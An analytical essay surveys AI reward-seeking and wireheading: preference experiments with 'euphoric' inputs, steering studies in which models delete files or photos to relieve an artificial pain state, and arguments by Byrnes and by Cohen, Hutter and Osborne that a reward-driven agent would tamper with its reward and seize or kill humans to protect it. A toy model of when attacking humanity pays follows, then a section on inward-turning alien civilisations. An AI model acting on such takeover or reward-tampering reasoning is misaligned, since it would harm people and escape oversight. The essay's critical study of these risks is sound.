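According to the Center for AI Safety, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, though only in settings it describes as contrived. The center also reported in a newsletter that models preferred descriptions of something like a cosy afternoon to a cure for cancer, and rated some dysphorics, which are inputs optimised to be as unpleasant as possible, as worse than a large-scale nuclear war.

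A model's choice of the optimised text over a human life mostly shows that the optimisation worked, rather than that the model would give up the world for a pleasant input. The optimiser produced the text by rewarding it for winning hypothetical comparisons, and the comparison with a human life is another of these. The choice didn't affect whether anyone lived or died, and the model had no task of saving lives to abandon.

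According to the newsletter, euphorics can cause "addiction-like behavior", in which models seek them strongly and repeatedly. Repetition is weak evidence of a craving, because any model with a stable ranking will pick its favourite option every time. Olds learned more by electrifying the floor, which showed how much of a shock a rat would endure to get brain stimulation. A comparable test would give a language model a real job and make it lose some progress each time it chose a euphoric.

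There is good reason to doubt that hypothetical choices predict behaviour on a real job. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured what seven models preferred in choices between outcomes in the world, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The preferences were very coherent, and utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted others with 94 percent accuracy on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. Each time, they told the model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low.

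Other models judged the entries without knowing what the prompt had promised. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time, so they could have done better.

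Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes in the world rather than euphorics, and a model might not believe that its essay will fund anything. Still, the result casts doubt on reading a model's hypothetical choices as goals. If a model that prefers saving one group of people doesn't write any better to save them, its preference for a sunny afternoon over a cure for cancer may not lead it to do anything either.

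*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing whether a supposed state of wellbeing predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and whether several measures of it agree. For a model trained to be happier or less happy, the paper also proposes checking that it still differs from the original when both continue the same conversation. This would separate a lasting disposition from the effect of the text the model is given, which was strong in Grok's ratings of its own experience.

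### Paying to end a bad state

Experiments on pain come closest to showing a model give up something in the world for a better internal state. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of several language models that corresponds to pain. The researchers added this direction while a model was working and let the model press a button to remove it. They made the alternatives to the button increasingly valuable to measure how much the model would give up for relief. This is closer to Olds's electrified floor than a hypothetical choice is, because pressing the button actually changes the model's internal activity.

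*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-ran choices of this kind, in versions where the option that brought relief also deleted files or photographs. With the pain direction added, the model deleted the files in about 36 percent of trials and the photographs in about 52 percent. In the original experiment's sham condition, it never pressed a harmful button. Taken alone, those figures would suggest that a model will sacrifice something in the world to escape a bad state.

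But much of the effect came from the order of the options. The model deleted the files in 54.0 percent of trials when the description of the relief button came first, and in only 18.8 percent when it came second. Without the original experiment's extra fine-tuning, the gap was wider, at 67.3 percent against 9.4 percent. The artificial pain seems to have made the model more likely to choose whichever option it read first.

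Order does not explain all the deletions, since some remained even in the less favourable position, and the pain direction led to more deleted photographs than a direction for sadness or a random one did. But when the relief button did no harm, the model pressed it in about 54 percent of trials with the pain direction added, compared with 82 percent in the sham condition. An agent trying to end its pain should have pressed the harmless button more often with the pain direction added.

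## An agent that controls its reward button and must keep it

The relief button was available in every trial of those pain experiments, so no model had a reason to protect it. An AI that wanted a particular button pressed and could foresee losing it would have a reason. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers what such an AI would want and what it might do once it became powerful. He calls building such an AI a terrible plan but expects people to be tempted by it.

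### How the AI comes to want the button pressed

Byrnes imagines an AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does. One part learns a model of the world, and another proposes plans. A third, the value function, estimates how good each plan or situation is. The programmers write the code that determines when the AI gets reward, and here they connect that code to a physical button on a wall.

The AI has to experience a few presses, not just hear about the button, much as people get addicted to drugs by taking them. The AI also has to see each press, perhaps on a video feed. The sight of someone pressing the button then comes just before every reward, so the learning algorithm attributes the reward to it. After each press, the value function moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward that followed. Suppose the reward is 1, the estimate starts at 0 and each press closes half the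 remaining gap. The estimate is 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two and about 0.94 after four. From then on, the AI favours any plan it expects to end in a press.

Byrnes adds that the AI should already understand the world well before the first press, and that the programmers should switch off competing motives such as curiosity, or at least make them much weaker than its desire for the button press. The programmers should also keep their promises, so that the AI trusts their offers. For example, they might give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw a billion dollars from the same account. They would wait a year before pressing, to check for lawbreaking. The AI would try hard to make the money, but only because it wanted the button pressed.

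This seems to contradict Turner, who argued that a robot trained to put rubbish in a bin would have reason to leave its reward button alone. Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that an AI will inevitably want its button pressed, and Byrnes explains how to build one that does.

Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward. A hungry person finds eating rewarding, but wants the food rather than the reward. By the same logic, he says, his AI isn't wireheading. Its utility function scores the state of the world, though only a very small part of it, and the AI cares no more about the rest than a reward-seeker does. Both kinds of agent therefore raise the question of how much of the world an agent would take over to protect one small part of it.

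### What it might do with power

Byrnes finds it hard to say what the AI would do if it escaped human control. It might force people to press the button repeatedly, or drug them so that they wanted to. It might build a robot to do the pressing, or build more buttons and connect them to itself. He thinks the AI would probably want to wipe out most or all humans if it could, because they might interfere with the button. It might instead "domesticate" people into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. In either case, its goals would conflict with humans staying in power, because they could use that power to destroy buttons.

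He is uncertain because the AI chooses a plan using its current value function and learns only afterwards how rewarding the result was. An AI that had just gained control of the world would face choices unlike any it had met before, and nobody can reliably predict how a learned value function would rate them. The AI would correct ordinary mistakes as it learned, but if it had rewritten its own code, it might be unable to undo the change. It might also deliberately avoid some experiences, as people avoid addictive drugs, and so never learn how rewarding they are.

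Some commenters on his post doubt that the desire would stay fixed on the button. One points out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. The AI might similarly come to seek the internal state that a press produces, which would be withdrawal in the full sense. Byrnes replies that addicts want to quit because they have other drives, which his AI would lack. If it pressed other red buttons, it would get no reward and soon learn that only the real one gives it. He accepts that the AI might build its own button and wire it to its reward channel.

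Another commenter asks whether the AI, on reflection, would also value the things it had used to predict presses, such as knowledge and resources. If it did, it could use much more of the world, because it would have no reason to stop at what it needed to keep the button. A third observes that reward might make an AI more capable, whereas drugs usually make people less so. Olds's rats were no threat to the experimenter while absorbed in their levers, but an equally absorbed AI might still plan very well.

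### The argument that a capable agent will tamper with its reward

Byrnes's programmers create the desire on purpose. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent could seize control of its reward without anyone intending it. Their agent has to learn its goal from what it observes.

They illustrate this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1 while the box still shows 0.6, the box hypothesis is wrong. The designers wanted the agent to improve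 the world, but no observation can refute the camera hypothesis, because the reward does come through the camera.

In an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six premises of the paper one by one. Applied to the box and the camera, they are roughly these:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
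2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever one is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Lasting control of the camera is one such achievement.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win, so people who tried to take back control would lose.

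The agent has reason to run the test if enough steps remain. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1 percent, and the test might lose it one step's reward, or 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.4 on every later step. With 999 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, which is well above the possible loss of 0.6. With nine steps left, it is only 0.036, and the agent should skip the test. Cohen accepts that short horizons cast serious doubt on the fourth premise, but he expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

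### Objections to the premises

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* casts doubt on the first premise, because an agent that isn't trying to get reward may never wonder where reward comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to discover early what produces reward in each game and then pursue that. He thinks this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that found the strategy useful in games would try it elsewhere.

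The reply shows that a versatile agent needs to understand where reward comes from, but not that it will want reward above everything else. Like Gandhi with his pill, an agent may see how to get more reward and refuse because getting it would change what the agent cares about. Cohen seems too confident in treating the matter as settled.

He also rejects the comparison with people. Most people don't pursue surges of dopamine regardless of the consequences, but he attributes this to innate wants such as sexual attraction. An artificial agent that learned all its goals from reward might have nothing to stop it from pursuing reward that way. Byrnes's instruction to switch off the AI's other motives would put that AI in the same position.

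The third premise probably fails for some narrow systems. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, the simplest explanation of its reward is that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. To suspect that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer, it would first need the idea of a computer. Cohen expects this protection to disappear in agents that do useful work in the real world, because they will need a detailed model of that world.

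*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes designs meant to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. In one, the agent judges the future by its current reward function, much as Omohundro's chess machine does. Cohen replies that the agent could leave the function unchanged and feed it false observations. He thinks this remedy works only if the designers can give the agent a perfect model of its environment, which nobody knows how to write.

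Cohen later noticed that the argument also requires the agent to be able to carry out the test. Suppose an agent stops seeing its rewards and knows that it won't see any more. It still wants to maximise the reward it would have received, but it can no longer test which of the two hypotheses is true. The best it can do is to satisfy both. It would put the paper in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to making the number on the box as high as possible. By assumption, that number is high only when the world is in a good state, so this agent would still leave people well off despite using so many resources.

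The essay's title comes from Cohen's estimate of the risk that AI wipes out humanity if people build human-level AI by 2070. He assigned a probability to each way of avoiding that outcome, such as enforced laws or developers whose agents all happen to violate a premise. Adding these as if they never overlapped gave at most a 61 percent chance of survival, and so at least a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. He describes the probabilities as deliberately optimistic, but they are personal judgements, and someone who doubts the first premise could reasonably choose very different ones.

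The first four premises explain why an agent would come to want control of the camera, and the last two explain why it could get and keep that control. Even if all six hold, they do not explain why the agent would go on to take everything else, so they are not enough on their own to show that catastrophe would follow.

### More resources for a little more certainty

Cohen and Hutter supply that step in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. The agent never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will record a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference will damage the camera, so people would be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth.

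Bostrom calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at our expense. His example, as summarised in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, is an AI that only wants to make ten paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are ten, so checking again always serves its goal better than stopping.

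Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if exactly ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. If it is 99.9 percent sure of its count, its expected utility is 0.999, and a better scanner that made it 99.99 percent sure would add 0.0009. The AI would pursue even that small gain because it has no other use for its resources. The button is a harder case because it has to keep working, whereas the ten paperclips only have to exist once. The AI therefore has to consider whether the button will work in the future as well as whether it works now.

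Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) apply similar reasoning to wireheading in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They write that an AI that hacks itself, though it might sound harmless, might best achieve its goal by surviving for a very long time or by running many copies of itself at high speed, and that transforming the Earth might be the best way to do either. They offer this as an illustration and take no position on whether it is true.

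Survival is the more general of their two reasons because it helps any agent that counts future reward. It is why Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker behaves like a survival agent. Extra copies help only if the AI's utility adds up the reward of every copy or if it needs spares, and higher speed helps only if the AI counts reward by computing step rather than by calendar year.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group notes, objects that people who fear AI project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power, but Bostrom's AI wants only ten paperclips and takes resources to achieve that goal.

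A more promising reply in the notes' comment section is that people don't optimise everything but settle for an answer that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An AI that stopped checking at 95 percent certainty would not need the better scanner. But a designer would have to build that stopping rule into the AI's goal, and the rule would have to cover everything the AI did. An AI that needed only 95 percent certainty might still build a planet-sized scanner if that were the first good-enough plan it found.

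### Taking the button and leaving

There is a strong case that such an AI would leave people alone, because it needs only one button, a computer and a source of power. Suppose the computer uses 100 megawatts, as a large data centre might. It could run on about 0.37 square kilometres of solar panels in space, if they were as far from the Sun as the Earth is and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries more than a billion times as much power as the computer would use. The AI could build a new button, wire it to itself and set off for an asteroid. It would have taken almost nothing that anyone else wanted, so few people would have a reason to follow it.

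Attacking humanity would put the button in danger. People who had been ignoring the AI would try to destroy it, possibly with the help of other AIs. The war could also wreck the factories that make its spare parts. Hiding might take fewer resources than fighting, and so might offering people useful inventions in exchange for its safety.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that an AI might kill its opponents because that takes fewer resources than containing them, as with executing a criminal rather than jailing one. Their comparison omits a third option, moving away from the opponents, which may take very few resources for a machine that can operate anywhere with sunlight.

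One reply is that leaving deals only with the threats that exist when the AI leaves. The people left behind would keep developing technology, and in a few centuries they might expand to its asteroid or build another superintelligence that wanted the same materials. An AI that expected this might prefer to act while it was far ahead. But it could prevent a rival without killing everyone, by staying and forbidding anyone to build one. People would then survive but lose control over part of their future.

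Another reply is that "a button and a power source" wouldn't be enough. Solar panels degrade and chips fail, and replacing them takes mines, refineries and factories, so the AI would need a small industrial economy that can repair itself. An attack wouldn't solve this problem, because it would kill the people who make the chips. Until the AI could make everything it needed, it would have a practical reason to keep its suppliers alive. That reason would disappear at about the time when the AI could safely leave.

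Even an AI that wanted to be left alone could leave behind helpers that kept actively guarding its reward after it lost interest in the world. Cohen imagines an agent that secretly creates another agent to gain power and protect its reward. If people then turned off the original, the helper would keep securing the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running.

The AI has to compare the risk of attacking people with the risk of living alongside them for a very long time. If it is powerful enough to leave safely, it may also be powerful enough to win a war at little risk, so it might attack even though leaving would take few resources. Its choice also depends on how much it cares about the distant future.

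### A simple model of risk and patience

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent receives a reward of 1 each year for as long as it keeps its button. Each year it has a probability h of losing the button for good, and it discounts later reward by a factor g per year. The first year's reward is certain. The second is worth g(1 − h), the third is worth g²(1 − h)², and so on, for a total of

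V = 1/(1 − g(1 − h)).

Suppose people pose a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and removing them would cut the total risk to 1 in 1,000,000. If the agent attacks, it faces the lower risk if it wins and gets no more reward if it loses. It should attack if its chance of losing is below 1 − V₁/V₂, where V₁ is the value of living with the higher risk and V₂ the value of living with the lower one.

| Yearly discount factor g | Value at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Value at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Highest chance of defeat worth accepting |
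|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

For an agent that doesn't discount future reward, the lower risk makes the future a thousand times as valuable, so it would attack even with a 1 percent chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lower risk adds only about 0.9 percent, so the agent would attack only if it were more than 99 percent sure of winning.

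Impatience is less reassuring than the table may suggest, because it limits the risks an agent will run but not what the agent will take when taking is safe. A superintelligence that was 99.99 percent sure of winning would attack even with a discount factor of 0.9, if its only choices were to attack or stay put. It would also take large risks to counter an immediate threat. If people had an even chance of destroying the button in any given year, the future would be worth only about 1.8 to the impatient agent, and it would accept up to an 82 percent chance of defeat to reduce that yearly risk to 1 in 1,000,000.

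But the agent can also leave. Suppose that once it has moved to its asteroid, breakdowns and accidents pose a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and people add another 1 in 1,000,000. Even an agent that doesn't discount would then gain only about 10 percent by removing people, and would accept no more than a 9 percent chance of defeat. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would gain less than a thousandth of 1 percent, so it would do better to spend its effort on preventing breakdowns.

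So the case for leaving is strongest if distance makes people a small part of the total risk and keeps them that way. It is weakest for a patient agent that expects people to become more dangerous, because the model's constant h then understates the threat. A patient agent also has reason to keep reducing the risk from breakdowns. Without discounting, V is 1/h, so every tenfold cut in risk makes the future ten times as valuable, and more shielding is always worth having. With a discount factor of 0.9, V can never exceed 10, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 it is already at 99 percent of that limit.

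Developers can choose the discount factor in some training methods, but its effect depends on the time period it applies to. A discount factor of 0.999 per year makes an agent patient. If the agent takes one step per second and the factor applies to each step, a reward an hour away is worth less than 3 percent of its undiscounted value. Such an agent would have almost no interest in next year's electricity. It would also be useless for any project that took a month, so developers have a strong incentive to build more patient agents.

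### Rewards with a ceiling

Limiting how much the agent can gain can also weaken its motive for taking over. Bostrom describes such a scheme in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Byrnes reprints. The AI wants "cryptographic reward tokens", secret sequences of numbers that its designers generated before they built it. It can't produce them by altering its own reward signal. The designers hand them over at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and can quickly destroy them if it tries to seize them.

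The AI's utility is bounded. It gets 99 percent of the maximum from the first token, 99 percent of what remains from the second, and so on, so its utility after one, two and three tokens is 0.99, 0.9999 and 0.999999. Bostrom supposes that rebelling would always carry at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1 percent. If losing one token also means losing all the later ones, cooperating has an expected utility of more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token alone. Rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.98, even if success would secure every token. The AI therefore cooperates, though the margin is very narrow. The same comparison holds at every later stage, because the utility of the next token and the total utility of all remaining tokens shrink in the same proportion.

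The scheme could also reduce the AI's footprint. A reward button has to keep working, but if the AI's utility counts the tokens it has received, nobody can take those away. After three tokens, the AI has only a millionth of its utility left to gain.

But if the AI wanted anything besides tokens, even something worth only 0.00001, that desire would then outweigh all the tokens still to come, and the designers would lose most of their influence over it. The ten-paperclip problem would also return, because an AI with almost nothing left to gain from new tokens might gain more by checking that the first three were genuine.

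Bostrom himself raises other problems. The AI may not trust the operators, who could change their minds, demand more or fail to notice that it had done its part. If it judges this risk greater than the risk of seizing the tokens, it has an incentive to seize them. The operators must also be able to tell whether its work is in their interest. Byrnes adds that parts of the scheme require simply giving an AI a utility function, which nobody currently knows how to do. He thinks the tokens could still work with an AI trained as he describes, but would be only marginally better than a button on a wall.

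A simpler proposal is an agent that cares only about rewards of exactly 0 or 1 and treats any other number as 0. This would remove the motive of Yampolskiy's hypothetical machine, which turns the universe into memory to hold an ever larger number. It would also make punishment meaningful. An ordinary reward-seeker could ignore a threatened penalty of a million if it could take control and give itself a reward of a trillion, whereas no reward the binary agent gave itself would be worth more than 1 to it.

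But the binary agent would still take control if that made a reward of 1 more likely. If it expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 when it obeys and 0.97 when it rebels, it will rebel. People could try to reverse these odds by making rebellion harder and rewarding honest work more reliably, but they sometimes punish obedient behaviour by mistake and miss real takeovers. A superintelligence might also finish taking control before anyone could react.

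A limit on each reward doesn't limit the total either. The reward in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example never exceeds 1, but their agent would still seek all the energy it can get so that it can keep receiving that 1 for ever. The agent in the model above also gets at most 1 a year, and without discounting it would accept almost any risk to make those years last. A binary agent that counted only its next reward would have no reason to secure the distant future, but it would still rebel if that raised its chance of getting the next reward.

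## Civilisations that turn inward instead of spreading through space

Some writers think that civilisations on other planets have already turned inward, and that this is why we have seen no sign of them. They are trying to solve the Fermi paradox, which goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in conversation where everybody was. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars and is about ten billion years old, so a civilisation that arose early has had plenty of time to cross it, yet nobody has found a signal, a spacecraft or an abandoned machine. A civilisation that old would probably have built superintelligent machines or turned into them, so an explanation of its silence may also be a prediction about AI.

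### A trend towards smaller and denser minds

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed that every sufficiently advanced civilisation leaves ordinary space for what he calls inner space, where it computes at ever smaller scales and does more with less space, time, energy and matter. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* suggests that a 1932 essay by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky may be the earliest hint of this idea. Tsiolkovsky thought that beings on older planets had already reached a state of perfect intelligence.

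A mind has a good reason to be small, because signals between its parts can't travel faster than light. At that speed, a signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth and about 33 trillionths of a second to cross a centimetre. A mind the size of a sugar cube could therefore pass messages between its parts over a billion times as fast as one the size of a planet. A mind split between Earth and the nearest star beyond the Sun would wait more than four years for each message.

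Smart expects the trend to end in something like a black hole. He suggests black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and travelling into the future, since time runs slowly near them. He also suggests civilisations might eventually meet and merge there. The philosopher Clément Vidal, who works with Smart, also thinks black holes attract advanced civilisations. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, a civilisation that drew its energy from a rotating black hole might look to us like an ordinary X-ray binary, a system in which a black hole or neutron star pulls gas from a companion star.

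A civilisation can occupy very little space and still use up a great deal of matter. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be less than two centimetres across, but a civilisation that compressed its planet that far would leave no planet for anyone else.

Smart thinks that all civilisations turn inward because he sees the universe as developing much as an embryo does. Identical twins differ in many details, but both grow hearts and lungs. Civilisations may likewise differ in their languages and art and still pass through the same main stages. Several cosmologists believe that universes reproduce. If they do, Smart suggests in a 2021 essay, selection could have shaped their development as it shaped that of animals.

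That is a large claim to base on a conjecture about cosmology. Biologists know that embryos develop alike because they have watched many of them develop fully, but we have seen only one technological civilisation, and it is still at an early stage.

Smart says what would count as evidence. Young civilisations leak radio and television signals, and he predicts that every civilisation will stop doing so as it becomes postbiological. Later, its planet and atmosphere should also disappear from view. He expects planets with signs of life to be much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, because civilisations there would be older and more of them would have left.

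These tests would be hard to interpret. A civilisation's signals would also stop if it switched to cables or destroyed itself, and life might be rarer towards the centre of the galaxy because more stars explode there. A planet that vanished would be much better evidence, but astronomers have not yet found a civilisation to watch.

### Civilisations absorbed in pleasure

In an essay for Prospect, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests that aliens neglect space because they are too busy with computer games and other virtual pleasures. Evolution can't make animals want descendants as such, so animals want things that usually lead to descendants, such as rich food and attractive mates. Technology can supply the food, and images of the mates, without the descendants. Miller calls this "fitness-faking" and thinks it improves faster than our resistance to it. The greenhouse AI has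 the same weakness, since its designers could only reward a thermometer reading.

As evidence, Miller points out that inventors around 1900 worked on cars, aeroplanes and electric lights, whereas the companies that now receive the most patents include IBM, Intel and Sony. This evidence is weak because those companies' chips also run factories, hospitals and spacecraft.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, examine how artificial pleasure could damage a whole society. They think it very unlikely that it would cause extinction directly. Most people don't take opiates even though they know about them and could get them, and a society usually has time to ban or tame a dangerous pleasure. A pleasure would be more dangerous if people could make it at home from instructions, if it seemed harmless at first, and if it made users want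 more and gave them a reason to share it. It might then spread before anyone noticed the harm, and contribute to a collapse through falling birth rates, overdoses and neglect.

Turchin and Denkenberger also consider an AI that governs the world, finds a way to maximise its own reward and halts. The machines it controls, including medical implants and transport, would probably stop or behave erratically. The AI might have no more interest in anyone's resources, but its withdrawal could do great harm because people had come to depend on it.

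### Efficiency and pleasure lead to different places

In Smart's account, civilisations turn inward because it lets them think better, while in Miller's they do so because they enjoy themselves more. A civilisation that turns inward to think better may keep all its old goals, including goals about the outside world. It has moved its computers without necessarily withdrawing in the sense of caring only about its own internal states. It would also become more capable as it shrank, so it could send out a probe whenever it had a reason to.

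A civilisation that turns inward for pleasure loses interest in the outside world and may lose some of its abilities. Its members would be at a disadvantage against anyone who kept working and having children. Miller accepts this, and expects that some lineages will resist the temptation because they inherit more self-control, and that their descendants will take over. Turchin and Denkenberger also think that natural selection would probably prevent a permanent retreat into pleasure if a civilisation had enough time to adapt. Pleasure might therefore delay a civilisation's expansion by some generations, which is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

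### One exception can fill the sky

Withdrawal can explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if it is almost universal. Every faction of every civilisation must withdraw and never reverse that choice, because a single group that expands can spread across the galaxy.

Suppose our galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations, each with 100 factions able to launch probes, and that each faction has a 99.99 percent chance of never doing so. Of those 100,000 factions, we should expect about ten to launch probes. If the factions decide independently, the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. For at least an even chance that none does, each faction's probability of ever launching probes could be no higher than about 1 in 144,000.

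The independent researcher Sergey Ivliev estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) how quickly one civilisation that did not turn inward could spread. A probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If the civilisation sent a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years, and each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

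Smart answers that the factions don't decide independently. If the same developmental process acts on all of them, multiplying their separate chances is a mistake, like treating each baby's having a heart as a lucky coincidence. He allows for a few civilisations that stay in ordinary space, but regards them as developmental failures, which are very rare late in the development of any living thing.

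A reader of Smart's 2021 essay objected that faulty embryos die early, so the survivors are bound to look reliable. Smart replied that a mature organism is also more stable because it copes better with errors. Even if he is right, the objection about exceptions remains. An embryo that fails usually dies without affecting other embryos, but a civilisation that failed to turn inward could multiply, as a cancer cell does. Cancers are common in old animals even though very few of their cells start one.

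Smart also thinks that advanced civilisations may come to consider it wrong to send messages or probes, because a civilisation that received one would become more like the sender, making the universe less diverse. This could restrain civilisations that care about diversity, but it only helps to explain why we see no sign of others if all civilisations care about it.

An exception might spread less easily than the objection assumes. Ivliev describes a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis in which colonies can travel only a limited distance and some lose interest in going further. If too few continue, the expansion stalls and leaves large regions empty, and we may live in one of them. This is a good reply for colonies of living beings, who might be content to settle down, but it is less convincing for probes designed to keep going.

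A single AI that controlled a civilisation and preferred to stay at home could also stop any faction from leaving. But to do this for billions of years, it would have to watch everyone who might build a rocket and have the power to stop them. An AI like the one that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine, which simply halts, couldn't enforce anything. So this explanation for why a civilisation stays at home requires a ruler with extensive control over others. It also applies to only one civilisation, unless the ruler's reach extends to other stars.

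### Why an inward civilisation might still send backups

Ivliev argues that a civilisation could do most of its computing at home and still have good reason to spread. He is answering Sergey Popov, who suggested in 2026 that civilisations will leave their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire that served only prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that such an empire would be pointless, but he thinks a rational AI would want a copy of what it valued somewhere else, because one disaster could destroy everything a civilisation keeps in one place.

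He compares the value of a backup with its cost. Let V be the value a civilisation places on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage. Let p be the probability, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation without backups, and let c be the cost of the backups as a share of its energy. It should make them if

pV > c.

Sending probes could take very little energy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar panels in space, turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, would supply that in about two days. Ivliev has in mind roughly one probe a year for 10,000 years. His energy figure leaves out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down on arrival, but even a thousand times as much energy per probe would require only the steady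 output of one large nuclear reactor. If V is 1, p is one in a thousand and c is one in a billion, a backup is worth a million times c.

He concedes that a civilisation would have no reason to make backups if every bit of energy did more good when used for computing at home. He thinks this requires either that p is zero or that the civilisation places no value on its long-term future. He finds a p of zero implausible, because stars age, AI systems fail and factions fight. He calls indifference to the long-term future coherent but unusual, and adds that his argument needs only a few civilisations that want backups.

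An agent that had withdrawn might well meet the second condition. If it cared only about its own stream of experience, neither an archive around another star nor a copy of itself would benefit it, unless it counted the copy's experience as its own. It would also have to be patient, because a probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light takes about 420 years to reach the nearest star. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 a year would value a reward that far off at less than a billionth of a billionth of its undiscounted value. With a factor of 0.999, it would value the reward at about two-thirds. Ivliev's argument is therefore strongest for a patient civilisation that turns inward for efficiency, and weakest for an impatient agent that wants only its own pleasure.

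The inequality also omits the risk that the backup becomes a rival. Let q be the probability, over the same period, that the machines around another star change their goals and destroy the civilisation that sent them. The civilisation should then make backups only if pV > c + qV. If p is one in a thousand and q is two in a thousand, it should stay at home even if probes cost nothing. Ivliev proposes limiting how far the probes can multiply, inspecting them and building in ways to shut them down. That would help, but the home civilisation would be slow to notice trouble at a station 100 light years away, because a question and its answer would take 200 years.

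### What quiet expansion would take from others

Ivliev predicts that small probes, rather than an empire, would spread through space. They would travel slowly, hibernate for long periods and rarely send messages. They would use only a little local material, for repairs or to build a few more probes. Some would carry scientific archives, genomes or embryos. If they found a planet with life, they might observe it from a distance and settle on an airless moon instead.

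Neighbours would have little to fear from such machines, but much of the restraint comes from Ivliev's assumption that the civilisation wants to preserve life and study other biospheres. An AI that only wanted to protect a reward button would have the same reason to make backups, and it might stay quiet to avoid attracting enemies, but it would have no reason to spare a living planet that it could safely use.

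Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation near us ever became able to build and repair industry in space without help from its home planet. If one had, he thinks, some of its probes would probably have reached our region by now. But a dormant ten-kilogram machine on an asteroid would be extremely hard to find, and he acknowledges that astronomers have done little to look for such objects. Because the expansion he predicts would be so quiet, we can infer little from not having noticed it.

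### Civilisations in slowed time

A civilisation could also withdraw from the rest of the universe by slowing its own time. Someone who crosses the galaxy at nearly the speed of light ages very little, but comes home to find that everyone she knew died tens of thousands of years ago. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) propose solving this by moving the entire civilisation into slowed time, either on very fast ships or in orbit close to a giant black hole. A civilisation might also do this to reach a later age when the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

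Near a black hole that doesn't spin, an orbit of radius r slows time by a factor of

Γ = √(r / (r − 3M)),

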